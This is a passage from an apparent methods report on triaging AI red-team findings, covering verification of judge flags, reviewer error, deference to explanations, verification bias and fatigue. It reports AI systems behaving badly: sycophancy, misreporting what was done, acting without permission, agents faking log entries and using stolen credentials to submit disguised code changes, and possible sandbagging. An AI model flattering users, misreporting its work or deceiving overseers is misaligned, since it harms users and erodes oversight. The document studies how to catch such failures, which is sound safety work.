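The inputs also become guesses. If a flag has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being a failure that would mean a loss of 10,000 hours, the expected loss is one hour, and a check is just worthwhile under the figures used above. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is six minutes, and a check isn't worthwhile. A few hundred labelled transcripts are too few to distinguish between those probabilities.

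Even with perfect inputs, an expected-loss calculation treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 20,000 hours as equal to a certain loss of 20. That is reasonable if the losses average out over many releases, but a harm that happens once and can't be undone doesn't average out. The losses may also fall on different people. A programmer who checks a comment usually benefits from catching the bug, but when a model developer skips flags to save reviewer-hours, its users or the public may suffer the harm.

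For the worst failures, a red team can set a minimum recall first and use the formula only for everything else. It might list a few severe categories and require reviewers to read every flag in them, at the judge's loosest threshold. If time runs out, the team extends the review or restricts the release instead of tightening the threshold. The list has to be short, or doubtful severe flags will take up all the review time. Any such limit still implicitly weighs harm against review time, since the team could always have read more. But others can question a written rule before the release more easily than a guess inside a formula.

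How much checking is justified also depends on how easily the developer can reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within days, which limits further harm from a missed failure. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. The same failure therefore justifies more checking before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

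### Two release decisions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Standard evaluations looked good, and OpenAI launched the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

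The favourable results should have done little to reassure the testers. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so the model could do well on the standard tests whether or not it was sycophantic. The user trial may even have favoured a sycophantic model, because people often like agreement. A result that is equally likely with or without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds of failure unchanged.

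OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it on subjective grounds, but it could also have tested the concern. Suppose, for illustration, that a targeted test for sycophancy would have taken 40 hours and that a bad launch would do as much damage as losing 1,000 hours of work. Ignoring false alarms, the test would be worth running if the testers had more than a 4% chance of being right. To justify skipping it, the real chance would have to be very low, or the test would have to take very long.

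One bad launch doesn't show how often testers' unease is correct, and companies rarely publish accounts of vague worries that came to nothing. OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even if the evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described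 a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and making it persist when a task becomes difficult.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got a new model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned. This is only a rough measure of the delay the findings caused, because GPT-6.2 is a different model and OpenAI would have spent some of that time developing it anyway.

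It's also unclear how much the delay improved safety. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety summary from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released a model with a weakness similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1.

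If the findings about GPT-6.1 had been wrong, OpenAI would have delayed the release for nothing. A false alarm about a severe failure can therefore waste far more than the half hour assumed above. Suppose that one false severe flag in 1,000 survives review and delays a release, and that the delay is as bad as losing 5,000 reviewer-hours. *F* is then five hours. For a failure worth 2,000 hours, the threshold rises from 0.03% to 0.26%, which is still low enough to justify checking very doubtful flags. A better way to avoid needless delays is to have a second person verify each severe finding before it reaches the people who decide on the release.

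## Checking whether a flagged finding is real

A second person will catch a false finding only by checking something the first person skipped. Proper verification takes six checks. Doing them in order saves time, since there is no point in rating the severity of something that isn't in the transcript.

| Check | Common shortcut | How the shortcut shows in the review log |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript shows what the flag claims | Reading the judge's explanation instead | The note repeats the judge's wording and points to no passage |
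| The behaviour recurs on repeated runs | Trusting a single run | There is no count of runs and failures |
| It breaks a rule written beforehand | Deciding that it "feels wrong" | The note names no rule, or the rule is newer than the transcript |
| The harm is real | Reacting to the topic or the tone | The note describes the request, not what the response would let someone do |
| The test set-up did not cause it | Assuming that the task was fair and the tools worked | Nobody opened the task files or the full instructions |
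| The severity is right | Keeping the judge's rating | Final ratings almost always match the judge's |

### Where the six checks go wrong

An agent's log can be wrong about what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. In one attempt, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

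Agents can also fake log entries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some commands as others. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique. Still, a reviewer should compare an agent's log with the files or accounts it changed, if they still exist.

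Repeated runs can show how often a failure occurs, but they can't prove that it never happened. If a model fails in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that ten repeats will show no failure, and it takes 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the failure again. Someone also has to read the repeats, since the judge's false positives can look like a rare failure.

The rule has to be set before the reviewer reads the transcript, because people's standards shift while they read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants' idea of a correct result changed as the agent worked, and one participant noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. If a transcript shows something bad that no rule covers, the reviewer should record a gap in the rules. The team can then write a new rule and apply it to the whole batch, including flags it has already rejected.

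Responses that sound harmful are often of little use for doing harm. Gao notes that the makers of the StrongREJECT judge found many jailbreaks to be "empty", meaning that the model doesn't refuse but says little of use. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes sensible instructions for annotators: score the response and not the request, ignore polish, and ask whether the response would materially help someone do harm. Suspicious agent behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. In one run in the MALT dataset, an agent gave up after using about half of its allowance on a task that people and other models had solved. METR warns that such behaviour isn't necessarily sandbagging.

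The transcript alone may not reveal what the test set-up contributed. For MALT's prompted sandbagging runs, METR had another model delete mentions of the instruction from the reasoning traces. A reviewer who saw only an edited trace could easily conclude that the model sandbagged without being told to. The set-up can also provoke behaviour unintentionally. In the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The attack was still a real failure, but the team should repair the task and run it again before estimating how often the model would behave like this.

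Judging a finding's severity requires someone who knows how people use the product. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts a mailing-list discussion of three software flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of serious findings. One participant noted that none seemed to have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about the flaws' significance. The entries could also have been delayed, so their absence is weak evidence that the flaws were rated wrongly.

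### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers agree fairly well on how harmful ordinary outputs are. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rating red-team outputs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, a measure of agreement that resembles Cohen's kappa but also works for several raters and for graded scales. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators who disagreed were mostly one step apart, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which is where a yes-or-no queue divides findings.

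Agreement is slightly lower for agents and for written rubrics. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had two experts label 198 outputs from phone-operating agents, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked responses against specific rubric violations. Their kappa was 0.71 with a model judge and within 0.05 of that with each other.

Agreement is lower on hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had misclassified them. The sample contains prompts rather than outputs, but a review queue may resemble it more than the other samples, since most of the loose queue consists of a classifier's mistakes.

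Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judging intent in HarmBench conversations failed to agree unanimously on about 4% of conversations for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. Three frontier models that read the same detailed definition disagreed on only 8% for non-violent crime. Their higher agreement doesn't mean they are more accurate, because frontier models share many of their errors.

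Two annotators can disagree because one made a mistake or because they interpret the rule differently. Gao had two annotators label 80 responses that had fooled a judge, and they agreed on 75. All five disagreements were mistakes, since every response still contained the harmful content. In two of them, a refusal sentence at the start had misled the annotator, just as it had misled the judges. Better instructions would help with such mistakes, but they won't settle a difference in interpretation between two careful annotators.

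### When more than one label is defensible

*Paved with True Intents* labels an attempt to get ways to insult someone "completely harmful", the top level of its four-point scale. A team that reserves the top level for serious injury could defend a much lower label. Teams could also disagree about the unworkable instructions that Schwinn and colleagues counted as harmful.

A majority vote hides disagreements between reviewers, because a 2–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. It is better to keep both labels, with a reason for each, and ask whoever owns the rule to decide. If the rule doesn't settle the case, the problem is in the rule, and neither reviewer made an error. Until someone amends the rule, the team can report precision as a range. For example, if 10 of the 90 real failures in the loose queue were disputable, precision would be between 13.7% and 15.4%.

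### Reading the explanation instead of the transcript

A reviewer can read a judge's explanation in a minute, while a typical transcript takes 24 minutes. But the explanation may persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, and it was right on only 60.5% of them.

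| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

People followed the reasoning and verdict too readily, even though the page carried several warnings that these could be wrong. A verdict shown alone did not significantly lower accuracy, so accuracy seems to fall when the verdict comes with reasons or a confidence score. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate overall, so skilled reviewers may gain little from any of this assistance. The task was fact-checking, and results could differ for judgements of harm.

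*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that when a model's suggestion was wrong, 61% of participants adopted it, but their average accuracy on those questions was no lower than without help. Many of them would probably have been wrong anyway. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted people's ratings of its plausibility, even on common-sense questions.

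A second model is not a reliable check if it reads the first model's explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) added plausible explanations to wrong answers about images. Model judges then accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because they also accepted more of the correct answers, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

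Better-designed summaries save time but do not necessarily prevent errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with the interface, but no more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

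*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar habits among experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. Many ran generic checks that produced no evidence either way, because the results would have been the same with or without the defect.

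The three investigators in the Hugging Face investigation had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, which Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares to 10,000 novels. This was too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent reported made-up differences between two datasets. Another described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A separate analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the concern might have been overstated, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which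 was the message board the attacking agents used to coordinate.

METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. The model METR used was one of the two that took part in the attack, which may have made the summaries more charitable.

An explanation that argues for a flag therefore encourages reviewers to confirm it even when it is wrong, and a charitable summary encourages them to reject a real failure. It is safer to show reviewers where the suspect passage is, along with exact quotations that a simple program can check against the transcript. The judge's verdict and reasons can be shown after the reviewer has decided. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on an AI's advice less often when they decided before seeing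 it. Quotations can still be selective, so reviewers have to read the surrounding text.

### What weak checking does to the loose queue

Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the real failures they see and 20% of the false flags. Because most flags in the loose queue are false, that 20% can add many false findings to the confirmed set.

| | 169 strict flags | 416 added flags | All 585 loose flags |
|---|---|---|---|
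| Real failures confirmed | 66.5 | 19 | 85.5 |
| False flags confirmed | 19.8 | 79.2 | 99 |
| Share of confirmed findings that are wrong | 23% | 81% | 54% |
| Apparent precision | 51.1% | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| True precision | 41.4% | 4.8% | 15.4% |

Reviewers confirm 184.5 findings on average, but more than half of these are not real failures. This makes the judge's apparent precision twice its true precision overall, and five times for the added flags. According to the review log, each confirmed finding among the added flags took 42 minutes of checking, but each real failure confirmed took about 3.6 hours.

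If each false finding that reviewers confirm wastes 10 hours of engineers' time, confirming 20% of false flags uses an average of two hours per false flag, instead of the half hour assumed earlier. For a failure worth 20 hours, a flag then needs about a 10% chance of being real to be worth checking, up from 3.3%. The added flags, of which 4.8% are real, are worth checking with careful reviewers but not with these.

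A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct the apparent precision in the same way as the attack success rate:

true precision = (apparent precision − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

Correcting for reviewer error lowers the apparent precision of 31.5% to 15.4%. If the queue contained no real failures, reviewers would still confirm 117 of 585 flags, an apparent precision of 20%.

Agreement between reviewers only sometimes reveals the problem. If two reviewers with these error rates made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 71% of the loose queue, with a kappa of about 0.34, which is low enough to prompt questions. But if both trusted the judge's explanation and so confirmed the same 99 false flags, they could agree perfectly even though 54% of the findings they confirmed were wrong.

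### Recall that is always 100%

If reviewers check only flagged items, recall measured against their confirmed findings is always 100%, because those findings never include anything the judge missed. Even with perfect reviewers, measured recall is 90 out of 90 at the loose threshold and 70 out of 70 at the strict one, while true recall is 90% and 70%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a recall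 of 91%.

The correction weights each group up to its full size, as in the earlier example of a labelled sample, and lowers recall to 57%. The result depends heavily on a few cases. Corrected recall would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none, which is also the figure a red team gets when it checks only flags.

This bias doesn't always affect precision. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values, which include precision, remain unbiased if the test result alone determines which cases get checked. A red team meets that condition if it checks a random selection of its flags. If reviewers instead pick the flags that look most promising, the precision estimate will probably be too high.

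Checking unflagged transcripts less thoroughly than flagged ones introduces a different bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones leads to overestimates of both recall and specificity. A red team introduces this bias if people read the flagged transcripts while a second model skims the rest.

### Pooling findings from several tools

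Teams often compare tools by pooling the findings that reviewers confirmed from any of them and measuring the share each tool flagged. This favours the tool that flags most. If one tool flags the loose set in the invented batch and another flags the strict set, the loose tool has flagged everything in the pool, so it scores 100%. With perfect reviewers, the strict tool scores 78%, which is close to how it truly compares with the loose tool.

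With the weak reviewers, the strict tool's measured recall drops to 47%, because 79 of the findings counted as missed are false. Adding a third tool that flags all 10,000 transcripts would make the comparison meaningless. Reviewers would confirm about 2,075 findings, of which 95 would be real, and measured recall would be 100% for the third tool, 9% for the loose one and 4% for the strict one.

Pooling also underrates tools introduced after the pool is built. If a new judge catches 8 of the 10 failures that the loose threshold missed, those 8 count as false positives because nobody has confirmed them.

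*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of Begg and Greenes' method to three screening tests. The method uses the checked cases to estimate how many unchecked cases have the condition. A red team could group its transcripts by which tools flagged them and check some from every group, including the group that no tool flagged, because the method cannot produce an estimate for a group with no checked transcripts.

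### Tuning a judge on its own confirmed flags

Confirmed findings used as training data for a judge carry the reviewers' errors and the judge's own blind spots. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much reviewing a model's suggestions changes people's labels. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations by theme, some unaided and some with a model's suggestions.

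GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. These were subjective labels from non-experts, and specialists with a written harm rule may be harder to sway.

In the invented batch, suppose a team treats the 184.5 weakly confirmed findings as failures and everything else as harmless. A judge that reproduced those labels would have an F1 of 1, although 54% of its flags would be false. A perfect judge would flag the 100 real failures and get an F1 of 0.60. Its correct decision not to flag 99 false findings would count as 99 misses, and its correct flags on the 14.5 real failures labeled harmless would count as false alarms. Tuning to these labels would therefore move the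 judge away from the correct answers. If reviewers then confirmed the new judge's flags by reading its explanations, the next set of labels would repeat the errors.

### Remedies and their costs

**Blind second review.** The second reviewer should work blind, like the labellers who measure the judge, and also not see the first reviewer's verdict. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the experts could not see the model's name, the automated score or each other's labels, and a third expert settled disputes. Reviewing a random sample of 60 confirmed findings takes 10 hours. If the second reviewers are accurate, the sample gives the share of confirmed findings that are wrong to within about 13 percentage points.

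A bad result from the sample justifies a second review of all of the roughly 185 findings, which takes 31 hours. If the second reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as the first, but independently, both would confirm about 101 findings, 20% of them wrong. The improvement would be smaller if both groups took the same shortcuts. A third person would need another 14 hours to review the findings on which the first two reviewers disagreed.

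Reviewing a random sample of rejected flags is less productive. The roughly 400 rejected flags contain between four and five real failures, so a random sample of 60 would contain fewer than one on average. Second reviewers should start with the rejected flags in severe categories.

SRLabs advises that before anyone starts work on a software finding, someone should supply a minimal way to reproduce it, a failing test, or an argument that an attacker could reach the weak point. For a language model, the equivalent is the exact prompt and settings, with a count of failures over repeated runs. Running each of 20 failure modes ten times and spending 10 minutes reading each result takes 33 hours. Doing the same for all 184.5 confirmed findings would take over 300 hours, so the team should merge duplicates first. A severe failure that doesn't recur in ten runs should stay open.

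Reviewers should be able to mark a finding as "unsure". The annotators in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* put borderline responses in a middle "suspicious" band, and disagreement could trigger a second inspection. Jain and colleagues also let raters say they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and scored it as wrong. That scoring suits an experiment on accuracy, but in a review team it would push people to guess. If reviewers marked 10% of the loose queue as unsure and a senior colleague spent half an hour on each, the extra work would take 29 hours. Any severe flag still unsettled at the deadline should go to the people deciding on the release, marked as unresolved.

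## How fatigue and long queues change the result

The calculations so far use the same reviewer accuracy for every queue length. But a reviewer who recognises 95% of the real failures in a short queue may recognise a smaller share in a long one. People usually call this fatigue, but at least four effects can change a reviewer's accuracy, and they don't all produce the same error.

| Effect | What happens | Main error |
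|---|---|---|
| Rare-target effect | The reviewer sees few real failures and comes to expect none | Missed failures |
| Vigilance decline | Attention falls with time on task | Missed failures late in a session |
| Alert fatigue | After many false alarms, the reviewer dismisses flags by habit | Real failures rejected with little or no reading |
| Deference | The reviewer accepts the judge's verdict | False flags confirmed |

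### When real failures are rare

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss targets much more often when few of the images they search contain one. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained a target.

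Experts at work also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so some of the gap may have other causes. But all six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible on the mammograms.

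*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people showed no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other items, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This leads to more misses and usually fewer false alarms. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in this threshold, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

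The review classed a prevalence of 1% to 30% as low and 40% to 60% as medium. In the invented batch, real failures make up 41.4% of the strict queue and 15.4% of the loose one, so loosening the threshold moves the queue from medium prevalence to low. Only 4.8% of the 416 added flags are real failures, which is within the 2% to 5% range used in most of the low-prevalence experiments.

Reading transcripts is only partly like these tasks. Looking through a long agent transcript for one suspect command is a search, but deciding whether a short reply is harmful is closer to sorting items into categories. The effect can reverse in sorting tasks without feedback, where people start to include milder cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Red-team reviewers seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so a queue of mostly harmless flags might make them confirm too many. Caruso and colleagues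 found that feedback after every item strengthens the bias towards misses.

### Hours of reading

Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments made vigilance decline famous. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts.

The best evidence from real work comes from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which followed 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women and chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

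In earlier Norwegian data that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the number of cancers radiologists detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases in a session, and the number of false alarms fell by 19%. That study could not rule out that readers had left certain cases until later. Very long shifts look riskier. *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, whose rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. It also cites an analysis of 2.9 million examinations that linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies.

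These studies suggest that an hour or two of self-paced reading does little harm to experts' performance, but they don't cover a queue that lasts for weeks. Half of the mammogram readings took 36 seconds or less, while the loose queue would take one person 97.5 hours, or about two and a half working weeks.

Lapses of attention may also explain part of the rare-target effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If they are right, reviewers could miss rare failures because their minds wander, even early in a session.

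### Dismissal by habit

Hospital doctors override many of the automated warnings they receive. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. For drug-interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96%.

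These figures are weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the alerts may have deserved to be overridden. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override can reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision. In the loose queue, a perfect reviewer would reject 85% of the flags. A reviewer whose only mistake was missing 30% of the real failures would reject 89%. A manager who watched only the rejection rate would have trouble telling the two reviewers apart.

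Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used electronic health records to test two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, from too much work or the effort of picking out useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, they found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit. This is a correlation in past records, and visits with more alerts may differ in other ways.

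A red team would handle overload and desensitisation differently. Overloaded reviewers need fewer flags or more time. Merging duplicates should help with desensitisation, because a reviewer who has dismissed 50 flagged refusals that quote a harmful request may dismiss the 51st transcript without noticing that the model complied halfway through.

### Deference to the judge

The clearest numbers on deference to AI also come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

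The judge has flagged every item in a review queue as a failure, so reviewers who defer to it tend to confirm false flags. Deference alone could explain the 99 false findings in the earlier example of weak checking. It can also lead reviewers to miss a real failure that the judge rated as minor.

Reviewers are more likely to defer to the judge when it is usually right, as it was in the experiment. Reviewers of the loose queue would soon notice that 85% of its flags are false, and might start to dismiss them by habit instead. Wrong confirmations and wrong dismissals can cancel out in the totals, so a normal-looking confirmation rate isn't evidence that reviewers are reading carefully.

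Experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues found that people who review AI outputs defer to them. Neither group tested whether this deference grows over a long queue.

### Distress from harmful material

Some triage reviewers spend their days reading about suicide, abuse or violence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) cites a study in which 93.1% of content moderators had moderate to severe persistent distress, and those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Moderators read much the same material as triage reviewers, though many also screen graphic images and videos.

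*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers. In interviews for *AURA* (2024), content workers said that the better they were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about making it produce harmful output. One found it reassuring to run prompts from a prepared list because they were not the worker's own. A reviewer who only reads transcripts may avoid that guilt but is still exposed to the harmful output.

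Softening harmful text before reviewers read it may not reduce their fatigue. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that did this to hateful posts for moderators. The moderators took longer and their measured fatigue stayed the same, although interviews suggested that the changes could support their well-being. Softening is also a poor fit for triage if the reviewer has to judge how harmful the exact wording is.

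None of these studies measured whether distress makes reviewers less accurate, but a developer has reason to limit it anyway. To measure distress, a team could follow *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which compared US moderators with technology support workers using clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from the work.

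### When a longer queue confirms fewer failures

This example assumes that reviewers recognise 95% of the real failures in the strict queue of 169 flags, but only 70% of those in the loose queue of 585.

- Strict queue: 70 × 0.95 = 66.5 failures confirmed
- Loose queue: 90 × 0.70 = 63 failures confirmed

When the judge's recall rises from 70% to 90%, reviewers spend 69 more hours checking but confirm 3.5 fewer failures. The two queues yield the same number of confirmed failures when reviewer recall on the loose queue is 66.5/90, or 74%. That is 78% of reviewer recall on the strict queue, the same share as in the earlier comparison between judges with 90% and 70% recall.

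The table below applies drops measured in other tasks to the two queues, to check whether such a large drop is plausible. The last row uses a mammography result quoted in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

| Where the reviewer recall comes from | Recall, strict and loose | Confirmed, strict | Confirmed, loose |
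|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 95% and 70% | 66.5 | 63 |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 50% and 10% prevalence | 93% and 84% | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 50% and 1% prevalence | 93% and 70% | 65.1 | 63 |
| Evans and colleagues, 50% and 1% prevalence | 88% and 70% | 61.6 | 63 |
| Start and end of 100 mammograms | 78% and 66% | 54.6 | 59.4 |

Of the measured drops, only the one found in the laboratory when prevalence fell from 50% to 1% makes the loose queue worse. Real failures are about 15 times as common in the loose queue as targets were in the 1% condition, so the assumed drop from 95% to 70% looks pessimistic if rarity or time on task acts alone. But several effects could act together, and none of the experiments, which tested radiologists, students and crowdworkers, measured how accurately red-team reviewers work through a long queue.

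### Why a long queue need not mean a stricter judge

Adding flags to the end of a queue can't undo the confirmations reviewers already made. If they read the 169 strict flags first, with 95% recall, they confirm 66.5 failures before starting the other 416. Even if their recall then fell to 50%, they would confirm 10 more, for a total of 76.5. The loose queue does worse only if its length or low precision also makes reviewers read the strict flags less accurately.

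In a mixed queue, reviewers who see one real failure in every six or seven flags may raise their standard of evidence for all of them. They may also hurry, since a team that tries to check all 585 flags in 60 hours has about six minutes for each instead of ten.

Review order matters even if reviewers tire steadily. Suppose a single reviewer's recall falls in a straight line from 95% on the first flag to 45% on the last, an average of 70%. In random order, the reviewer confirms 63 failures. With the strict flags first, the reviewer confirms 74, because most of the real failures come up while recall is still high. A reviewer who stopped after the strict flags would confirm only 61.

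Adding reviewers also helps if the decline depends on how many flags each person has read. Four reviewers sharing the loose queue in random order would each read about 146 flags, and recall would fall only to 82.5% by the end. Together they would confirm about 80 failures. But dividing the queue doesn't change its precision, so each reviewer would still face the rare-target effect.

A better judge can shorten the queue at the same recall, and small differences in accuracy may matter a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

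Evidence that reviewers tire is not enough to justify a stricter threshold. A team should first try reading the findings that a stricter threshold would flag in a separate batch. It should tighten the threshold only if its own measurements show that the longer queue still lowers the number of confirmed failures.

### Measuring reviewers with planted failures

A team can measure reviewer recall by planting known failures in the queue and counting how many the reviewers confirm. Airports already do this with threat-image projection systems, which add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could audit radiologists in a similar way. No radiologist in their study reported noticing that a case had been planted.

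The planted test findings can be failures from earlier rounds that two people have confirmed independently. The team should remove model names and dates that would give these findings away, spread the findings across the start and end of the queue, and exclude them from the final counts. It should also plant known false flags, because otherwise a reviewer who confirms everything would score 100%.

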